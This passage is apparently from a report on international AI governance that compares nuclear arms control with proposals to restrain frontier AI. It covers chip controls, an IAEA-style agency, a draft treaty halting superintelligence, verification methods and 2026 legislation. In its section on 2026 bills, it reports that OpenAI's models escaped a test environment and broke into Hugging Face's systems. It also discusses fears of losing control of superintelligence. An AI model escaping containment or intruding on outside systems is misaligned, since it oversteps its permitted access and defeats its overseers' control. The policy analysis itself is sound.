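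Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers terms for describing rivalry and deterrence, helps them recognise approaches that are unlikely to work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her sample favours this conclusion, since people who think nuclear history holds no lessons for AI rarely write papers drawing lessons from it. A negotiator also needs to know whether an arrangement that worked for uranium would work for AI.

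### What the differences would do to an agreement

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the nuclear case because early policymakers took the technology's power seriously, argued about its uncertain effects and feared for human survival, while rival states competed to develop a complex science. But they listed seven ways AI differs from nuclear technology. The table compares their 2021 list with the events of 2026.

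| Difference in 2021 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies lead AI development, while states ran early nuclear work | Companies still lead, but a US order caused Anthropic to switch off two models in June |
| AI research is more open | Less true of the best models, some of which went only to selected partners at first |
| AI is already in wide use and easier to enter | Use has grown, but competing at the frontier costs far more |
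| AI's dangers are harder to see | Mythos made the danger to computer security easier to see |
| AI accidents are harder to prevent | Still true |
| AI is harder to verify | Still true, although inspectors have lost track of Iran's uranium |
| AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau | Still true |

Private ownership complicates an agreement on AI because treaties bind governments rather than companies. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. A government that signed a treaty would have to pass laws to control its companies and let inspectors into sites that hold trade secrets. There are precedents in the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space, and the NPT, under which governments answer for private nuclear plants. Money is a harder problem because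 someone would have to pay for any data centres that an agreement left idle.

Restricting AI would mean losing more civilian benefits than restricting nuclear technology does. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. A country that gives it up can burn gas or build wind farms instead. AI has uses in almost every industry, so a broad limit would affect many more people.

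Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero say that nuclear technology has a hard line, because only a bomb-maker needs bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, whereas an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear line is less clear than they suggest, since some countries separate plutonium for reactor fuel and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where the line is. Governments negotiated the nuclear line and could negotiate one for AI, perhaps based on training compute or tests of dangerous abilities, but they would have to revise it often as the technology improved.

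A more serious difference is that AI models are easy to copy. Intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing if a country ships reactors or centrifuges abroad, but anyone with a model's weights can send them over the internet. If a developer publishes the weights, users can cheaply remove the model's guardrails with a little more training. An agreement would therefore have to take effect before a developer trained or released a dangerous model, and it would have to protect the weights from theft. Disarmament would also be harder to prove. South Africa could dismantle its six bombs and let inspectors account for the material, but no country could show that it had deleted every copy of a model.

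Hiroshima showed governments what an atomic bomb could do, but no disaster has yet shown them the dangers of AI as convincingly. Without one, they may put too much weight on winning a race and too little on the danger. But Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Talks on Baruch's plan failed in 1946, when the memory was fresh. The IAEA began work twelve years after the bombing, and the NPT opened for signature eleven years after that. An AI disaster might make governments more willing to negotiate, but they would still have to agree on who moves first and what inspectors may see.

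Inspectors might have to catch much smaller violations of an AI agreement than of a nuclear one, because AI lacks the plateau that nuclear weapons have. A nuclear power that can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker gains little from more warheads. If two countries had 1,550 warheads each and one secretly built 50 more, the balance would hardly change. In AI, a small hidden lead could grow if the systems sped up their own development.

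The nuclear arms race continued after the military value of extra warheads had levelled off, and the world's stockpile reached about 70,000, far more than deterrence required. AI's military value may also level off. James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other. If he is right, even a large lead in AI would not let one of them safely attack another, although it could still bring economic dominance.

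Zaidi and Dafoe also compare the political circumstances. The countries negotiating in 1946 had just been allies in a catastrophic war, an advantage today's governments lack. But the United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than the great powers do now, so some conditions favour AI negotiators.

### Chips and fissile material

Because models are easy to copy, many proposals would control the chips used to train them, much as the nuclear system controls fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who have made one of the most detailed cases for controlling chips, accept that chips and fissile material differ in important ways.

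Advanced chips and the material for nuclear bombs are both scarce because they are hard to make. Uranium ore is fairly common, but enriching it takes a large plant. Physics keeps the amount needed for a bomb within a fairly narrow range, so the IAEA can use 8 kg of plutonium as its significant quantity. There is no equivalent number of chips. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that better methods halve the requirement every year. After three years 12,500 chips would be enough, and inspectors who checked only sites with more than 50,000 would miss the project. On the other hand, chips become outdated within years, while plutonium lasts for thousands, so cutting off new supplies would weaken a country's AI capacity over time but not the bombs it already had.

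Individual chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive and leave no particles for inspectors to collect. Large groups of chips are easier to find because they use so much power. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city. A thousand chips would need only 1.5 megawatts, which a large office building might use. Inspectors would therefore have a much better chance of finding a huge training project than a small one, unless the owner spread the huge one across many sites.

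The strongest argument for controlling chips is that the most advanced ones depend on a few companies, such as TSMC and ASML, whereas many countries have uranium. Horowitz and Kahn reply that this dominance is temporary and that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China despite American controls. They compare the nuclear system to an export cartel, which works only if outsiders cannot get the product elsewhere. A chip cartel would also give outsiders a reason to develop their own supply. China's chipmakers still trail the leaders, so the controls may delay China, but an agreement that depended on them permanently would be fragile.

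The biggest difference is that a trained model can spread without the chips that trained it. A country that steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium for every bomb, but one that steals a model can make as many copies as it likes and needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it. Sastry and colleagues find no direct nuclear parallel to this.

Controls on chips could therefore limit who trains the most capable models but not who uses them afterwards. Horowitz and Kahn think this makes the controls much less useful, because freely available models slightly behind the best may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. This objection is stronger against a plan to prevent everyday misuse than against one to prevent superintelligence, because building superintelligence would probably require the largest training projects, at least at first.

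### An IAEA for AI

The best-known proposal for a nuclear-style institution came from OpenAI, a company it would regulate. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The agency would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and limit how widely developers deployed them. The three thought tracking compute and energy use might make this practical. Companies could first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them.

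Altman had made the same comparison in testimony to the US Senate a few days earlier. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also proposed a body like the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has cited the agency as an example to follow. Companies have a commercial reason to like OpenAI's version, which would exempt models below the threshold from licences and audits. The exemption also makes the plan more practical, because inspectors could ignore nearly everyone who uses AI.

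The agency OpenAI proposes would be more powerful than the IAEA. The IAEA checks that governments have not diverted nuclear material, but national regulators decide whether a reactor is safe enough to operate. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states also choose which of their facilities the IAEA can inspect. If the United States and China could do the same with AI, the agency would miss most of the companies it was meant to control. Both countries would have to accept the kind of inspection that the NPT imposes on countries without nuclear weapons.

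The IAEA has struggled even though its job is narrower than an AI agency's would be. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said in 2019 that budget cuts and easier access to nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model*. An AI agency would have to compete with frontier developers for experts and keep revising its tests.

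Critics would prefer to regulate how people use AI. Horowitz and Kahn favour standards bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which coordinates rules for air travel. Klyman and Piliero suggest promises about behaviour, modelled on a US-Soviet agreement to avoid dangerous incidents at sea. Governments could, for example, tell each other about AI accidents or the start of a large training project. These measures would be easier to agree on, but they would not stop a developer from building superintelligence.

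Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether superintelligence is realistic. Horowitz and Kahn call it ambiguous and unproven, though they concede that it might give its creator a lasting advantage. OpenAI's leaders proposed their agency for that possibility and wanted it to leave ordinary AI alone. A government could accept most of the critics' arguments against an agency covering all AI and still want one for the largest projects.

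In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), the Russian political scientist Vadim Kozyulin, of the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, calls verification of a comprehensive ban "practically impossible" on technical grounds. He points out that AI has many users, spreads quickly and can be built into many systems, and that advanced work may be secret. The number of users and the speed of spread are much less of a problem for an agency that watches only the largest training projects. Secrecy is harder to overcome, because inspectors who could find a hidden project might also learn how a rival's military or companies use AI.

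Hatz cites a more optimistic study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks verification might be no harder than it has been for nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Röhrlich adds that governments adopted the nuclear safeguards they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. An AI agency could similarly start with weak powers and gain stronger ones, as the IAEA did after it missed Iraq's secret programme, but this is safe only if the first violation the AI agency misses is not disastrous.

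In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks a nuclear-style system may suit AI that could cause serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. The largest training projects might meet all three conditions. A dangerous model that anyone can download meets only the first, and Vermeer suggests that rules like those for genetic engineering might suit it better.

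### Whether rivals must both be vulnerable

Even a workable agency would need the consent of rivals, and after Baruch's plan failed, the superpowers took more than twenty years to agree on the NPT. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, attribute the delay to the balance of power. As Hatz summarises their argument, the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan because it seemed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after each superpower could threaten the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The RAND researchers think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean and see a benefit in restraint.

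The timing fits the argument that mutual vulnerability led the superpowers to cooperate. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* dates serious negotiations to 1965, by which time each superpower could do terrible damage to the other, even though the United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1968. But China had also tested a bomb in 1964, and the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had warned that Germany, Japan and others might follow. The superpowers may have cooperated mainly because they feared the same newcomers.

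The NPT also required little of the United States and the Soviet Union, since both could keep their bombs. Under a similar AI agreement, the United States and China might keep dangerous models away from everyone else while continuing to race each other. Mutual vulnerability may have been enough for that kind of bargain, but it did not produce limits on the superpowers' own strategic weapons until 1972.

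AI seems to meet Boudreaux and colleagues' condition only in part. The United States and China are both at risk from criminals or terrorists who get hold of dangerous AI. Fearon warns that general AI could make weapons of mass destruction available to many more people, which would threaten both governments, much as the spread of nuclear weapons did in the 1960s. This shared threat is probably the best basis for an agreement between them.

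The United States and China are less equally exposed to each other's AI than to each other's nuclear weapons. The United States has better access to advanced chips, so a freeze at present levels might look to China like another Baruch Plan. A government that expects to win also has less reason to accept limits, and may distrust a weaker rival who proposes them. An analysis published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, describes the two countries' goals for the world order as fundamentally at odds. Some strategists think the ability to sabotage each other's data centres could make the two sides more equally vulnerable.

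Both countries would also be vulnerable if people lost control of a superintelligence, whoever built it. But this danger would encourage restraint only if both governments believed in it, and neither can demonstrate it to the other the way the superpowers demonstrated their bombs and missiles. The superpowers could also keep their nuclear weapons despite being vulnerable to each other's, because each side could deter the other from using them. Deterrence would not work on an AI that its makers could not control, so the two governments would have to agree not to build it.

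In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They instead consider an international monopoly, which many scientists and officials wanted for nuclear technology in 1946.

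## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

An international monopoly would still build superintelligence, only with fewer competitors. A treaty could instead forbid anyone from building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its fifteen articles borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, and the drafters describe the numbers in their treaty as guesses that need more study.

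The drafters want a halt because they think developers are not on track to make a superintelligence whose goals are compatible with human survival. Automated training produces a model's behaviour without engineers writing it line by line, and even the developer cannot say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. The drafters argue that a government that put the risk of extinction at only 10% should still support a halt. The halt would last until researchers had a long record of solving such problems, which might take decades.

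One country could not achieve much by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore aims to include every country, starting with the United States and China.

### Limits on training and chips

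The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the treaty limits compute and treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
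| Any other training | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Any training | Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at a declared, monitored site |

The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and an H100-equivalent is an equal amount of computing capacity from any type of chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect very few individuals.

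The limit on training compute for new models is low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models and selling access to them. The treaty's technical body could also allow larger training runs for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

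Suppose a company owns 16 H100s, the most it could keep without declaring them. Each can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and the company achieves 50% of that speed on average. Together the chips perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second (16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5). They would reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for inspection, in 7.3 days and the 10²⁴ ceiling in two years. With 16-bit numbers the chips run at half the speed, so both times double.

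At the same 8-bit speed, 1,000 chips would reach the ceiling in 12 days and 100,000 chips in less than three hours. The rule on chips would therefore make forbidden training impractically slow on a small undeclared cluster, but training on a large hidden one could break the treaty within hours.

### Why the draft restricts research

These limits would not work for long if researchers kept finding ways to train models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years (10²⁴ divided by 3⁴, or 81). The 16 undeclared chips could then train it in nine days instead of two years. A single discovery can also bring a large reduction. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed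 by a factor of about seven.

The draft treaty would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on designing and manufacturing better AI chips. Its technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

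Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think inspectors would have to watch relatively few people. Leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and only a few hundred of them may be critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues also cite nuclear precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone discovers it, even a private citizen. A centre founded in 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

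The nuclear precedents are weaker than they look. The scientists who built the first bombs worked in secret for governments, whereas AI researchers have published their methods for years, and about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. American courts have never settled whether the government may suppress nuclear information that private citizens work out themselves. In 1979 the government dropped a case that might have settled the question, against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. The treaty's drafters also concede that a few researchers using ordinary computers might escape notice.

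Even an imperfect ban on research could delay progress considerably. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.3 each year instead of 3, an 81-fold reduction would take almost 17 years instead of four. But the drafters want a halt that could last for decades, so governments would probably have to lower the limits as methods improved. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

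### Two governments in charge

The draft would give the United States and China more formal power than the NPT gives its five nuclear-weapon states. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, controls the budget and appoints the head of the technical body. Either could veto that body's decisions. Together they could amend the treaty for every member, while other countries could only suggest changes. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

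Consensus would also weaken the inspections. Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the council's order. But the United States and China would both have to agree to the order, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates by having the two governments run their own checks with satellites and spies.

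Members would need the technical body's permission to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to countries outside the treaty, and the body would normally refuse. If an outside country still tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The treaty would let them sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware as a last resort. A member that did so would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips.

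A promise not to retaliate does not bind a country that never signed the treaty. A nuclear-armed outsider might respond with force to an attack on its data centres, so the threat of attack is more credible against weak countries than strong ones. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, but many governments would dispute that training a model counts as one. Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but inspectors have been unable to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium since then, which shows the danger of relying on force.

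The two leading countries would give up different things. The United States would lose its lead in AI models, as the drafters acknowledge. China would find it harder to catch up in chips, because the treaty restricts research on making them and requires American consent before China can buy chip-making equipment from another member. The draft includes no payment between them. In the first section's invented example, a country that expected to win the race would sign only if it received such a payment. Scher and colleagues instead expect both governments to sign once they fear superintelligence enough to stop wanting it.

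### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that owners use their declared chips as they claim and checking that nobody is using hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. The table combines the paper's assessment with those of Scher and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

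| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Who owns chips and where they are | Governments could start now; smuggled chips are a gap |
| Site inspections and cameras | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Ready, if governments allow access |
| Power and network monitoring | Whether chips are doing more work than the owner declared | Engineers still need to build and test secure devices |
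| Re-running declared work | Whether the owner's records are true | Needs computers that both sides trust and better tests for fake records |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has computed | Not secure enough; perhaps two to five years of development |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites, chips or research | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |

Satellites can spot large computing sites by their buildings, waste heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to begin monitoring sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by the tenth day and those with more than 100 by the hundredth. The smallest groups of chips might take two years to find, although the treaty sets a deadline of 120 days. Smuggled chips would be a serious problem from the start. The drafters think smugglers have probably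 taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. One promising method relies on the fact that chips training a large model together exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. Inspectors could require slow connections between groups of chips, which would leave enough capacity for answering questions but make large-scale training inefficient. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

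Inspectors could also add up the declared work and look for unaccounted chip-hours, much as the IAEA looks for missing plutonium. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed earlier, training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours, or 3.9% of the total. An owner who could account for 96% of the chip-hours might have broken the treaty with the remaining 4%. At a site ten times larger, 0.4% would be enough, so inspectors would also need other evidence.

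Inspectors could test the owner's records by repeating random parts of a declared training run and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a separate computer that the inspectors supply and operate, in a building where the owner controls what information leaves. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that helped defeat the 1946 plans. Both sides would still have to trust the equipment, and a determined cheat might be able to invent records that passed the test.

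Ideally, chips would keep a secure record of their own work. But researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of commercial chips, and manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even then, the United States and China would each have to trust chips that the other might have helped design or make.

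Simpler methods can help while engineers work on these problems. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 66%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a government could weaken all three at once by employing only a few loyal people. To encourage whistleblowers, the draft offers them and their families asylum and cancels any contract that would silence them.

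Inspectors would also have a harder job under the treaty than most research on verification has assumed. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips for months, but a project could break the treaty's rules with 1,000 chips in 12 days. Scher and Thiergart believe governments with enough political will could verify many AI agreements, even quite soon, but they also say that most of the methods they studied need years of development. An agreement signed now would therefore depend heavily on letting foreign inspectors into data centres, which is probably what the two governments would like least.

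Another weakness, which has grown since the treaty was drafted, is that it lets companies keep running existing models. The drafters allowed this because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reported in 2026 that coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. If inspectors also had to stop companies from using permitted models for forbidden research, they would need to know what users were asking the models to do. Scher and colleagues warned that this would be much harder than detecting new training, and might become impossible if governments waited too long.

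### The cost of waiting and the danger of enforcement

A long halt would delay any benefits that more capable AI might bring, such as cures for diseases. Scher and colleagues reply that people could still use today's models and develop specialised ones for medicine and science. This would preserve some of the benefits, but not those that depend on more capable general-purpose models. How much delay is worth accepting depends mainly on the risk. Someone could reasonably give up decades of medical progress to avoid what they believe is a 10% chance of extinction, but probably would not do so for a one-in-a-million chance.

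A shorter halt would have fewer drawbacks. The drafters accept that a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially, but they want an agreement that can last longer in case the problem proves difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked on using AI to speed up safety research, which could shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues object that early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem, and that more capable ones might themselves be dangerous. They argue that nobody should bet human survival on automated safety research, though they do not claim to have proved that it would fail.

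The treaty could also help governments abuse their power. They would know where nearly all large groups of AI chips were, monitor researchers and perhaps be able to switch chips off remotely. The drafters suggest limiting each authority's powers narrowly, requiring several countries to share control, and making the system more transparent. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it.

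That comparison is convincing only if, without the treaty, someone would build superintelligence and it would give its owner overwhelming power. Anyone who doubts either point has less reason to accept the new surveillance. Even a supporter of the treaty might worry that the United States and China could cooperate to hold back everyone else, since no third country could block them both, although each could block the other. Giving other countries seats on the Executive Council would reduce this danger but make consensus harder to reach.

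### Who would bear the lost returns

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would cost industry and financial markets money, but they do not estimate how much. Companies would keep their chips and could earn money by running existing models, while inspectors would control what else they did. In the first section's terms, owners would keep much of their income rights but lose some control rights.

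The drafters suggest that governments could buy some chips, or subsidise electricity for owners who moved theirs to monitored sites. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. But a company that could no longer train a better model would still own its chips, and US courts often refuse compensation for rules that reduce the value of property without taking it. The draft has no fund to replace the profits that investors expected from future models.

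Shareholders in frontier developers would probably lose first, because share prices depend on the expectation that better models will bring in far more revenue. A halt would save developers the cost of training those models, so some might become profitable sooner. But developers would struggle to earn enough to meet the spending commitments they have already made. If a developer could not pay, cloud companies, landlords and lenders would share the loss. Chipmakers would lose money too, because the Executive Council could limit annual production to little more than the replacement of old chips.

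Compensation would move some of these losses to taxpayers, who might object to rescuing wealthy investors. Without it, companies would have a strong reason to fight the treaty. The draft leaves the question of compensation to governments, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report did for the owners of uranium deposits.

### The bills of 2026

In October 2025 campaigners published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Tens of thousands of people signed. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban.

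The idea of halting superintelligence reached legislatures after a series of accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills that followed in Britain and the United States to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

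On September 8, British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that the bill would ban AI capable of seriously damaging national security by overpowering or evading the authorities. Like the treaty's definition, this describes a system that nobody could safely test, so the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", resources that could help build superintelligence. The law could matter because Google DeepMind is based in London, but a company could move the forbidden work abroad.

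More than 70 members of the two houses of parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first main debate, for November 13. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further without the government's support, since bills from individual members rarely become law.

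In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a broader bill that would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI research until the government adopted new safety rules. ControlAI advised on the bill. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* reports that the Republican majority in Congress is unlikely to support a bill that conflicts with the White House's plans for AI.

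Both bills would require their governments to seek a worldwide ban, since a national law cannot stop anyone from building superintelligence abroad. Miotti wants the United States to begin with bilateral agreements. He also argues that merely slowing AI development would not reduce the risk of extinction. This seems too strong, because a slower pace would give researchers more time to work on safety and engineers more time to develop ways to verify compliance with a ban.

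Scher and colleagues describe one gradual route to their treaty. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure lines of communication, warn each other before large training runs and test inspection methods together before accepting binding limits. Because both countries would take the same steps at each stage, neither would have to disarm or reveal its secrets first, as the United States and the Soviet Union each feared having to do in 1946. But models would keep improving during the early stages, and the drafters expect verification to become harder the longer governments wait.

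## Restraint without a global treaty: chip controls, shared benefits and the threat of sabotage

Governments could begin to restrain AI without waiting for every major power to sign a treaty. Countries that control the supply of advanced chips could form a club, accept rules for their own AI and refuse to supply countries that stay outside. Or, without signing anything, rival powers could threaten to sabotage any project that came close to dominance.

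### A club built on chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, under common standards that dealt only with catastrophic risks. They would also commit to sharing the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little, and to stopping outsiders from undercutting them, mainly by controlling exports of chips and perhaps also cloud computing and model weights.

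The commitments are meant to support each other. Shared benefits compensate countries for following the rules, and export controls stop outsiders from getting ahead by ignoring them. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to advanced chips and models.

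That penalty would deter small members more than large ones, because the club would lose most frontier developers without the United States and would lose ASML without the Netherlands. O'Keefe also doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their companies directly. Each country would instead write the common standards into its own law, and international experts and other members would check the results. He admits that this works best if private companies do most frontier development, because a government may go easy on a favoured company and easier still on its own project.

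Benefit sharing has a similar weakness. O'Keefe suggests subsidised access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. But a country that received chips or model weights could leave the club and keep them. If the club ran the models itself and offered remote access, it could cut off a country that broke the rules, but also one that had done nothing wrong, as Washington did to foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026. The help that is safest for the club therefore tends to leave the recipient most dependent on it. Cash is an exception, because the recipient keeps the money but cannot use it to train a model unless someone sells the country chips.

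*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* describes a looser arrangement called "NPT+". A few powers would keep the most advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, stop it from spreading and compensate the countries that went without. Unlike O'Keefe's club, it could include China from the start. It would also place fewer limits on its leading members, who could build as many data centres as they liked.

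Powerful states might accept NPT+ more readily than a cap on AI because it would protect their lead. Cheating would also matter less, since the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first. Tracking goods that cross borders is also less intrusive than inspecting what a country does at home.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager also explain how such arrangements weaken over time. Excluded countries resent what they lose, companies in member countries want to sell to them, and powerful members overlook violations by their friends. O'Keefe's model for export controls is COCOM, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg evaded its rules and sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. After the Cold War,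 a weaker agreement replaced COCOM.

NPT+ would be enough only if states became less tempted to take risks as AI improved. If each more dangerous system still brought a large advantage, the few powers inside the club would keep racing. Weak restrictions could make matters worse, because a state short of chips and afraid of its rivals might skip precautions to keep up.

### Pax Silica and the chip controls of 2026

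The nearest thing to such a club today is Pax Silica, an American-led group that began in December 2025 and aims to secure everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. By summer 2026 it included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

On November 15, 2026, ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to treat protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as a shared task. VOA reports that they also promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) proposes five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, the adoption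 of AI, supply chains, security hubs, and security and resilience. None of these subjects implies limits on how members develop frontier AI. Pax Silica therefore partly fulfills O'Keefe's commitment to restrict outsiders but does little to fulfill his commitment to regulate at home.

Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan was among the ten, although a chip embargo would depend heavily on both. The Dutch had declined to sign the group's founding declaration despite repeated American requests, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. By June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed them as members.

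Members said in the founding *Pax Silica Declaration* that they would try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. So far this has mostly meant treating partners as customers. Signatories get a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI products, but the Atlantic Council found that foreign companies appeared ineligible to join the packages that American companies sell abroad.

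The United States has announced a pilot project to modernise ports and customs, starting in Panama. Bean notes that a later phase could extend this help to Indonesia, which is not a member of the group. The project offers help with trade rather than a share of AI's profits, and its tracking data could also help Washington enforce its export controls. Bean found few other tangible results and mentions complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

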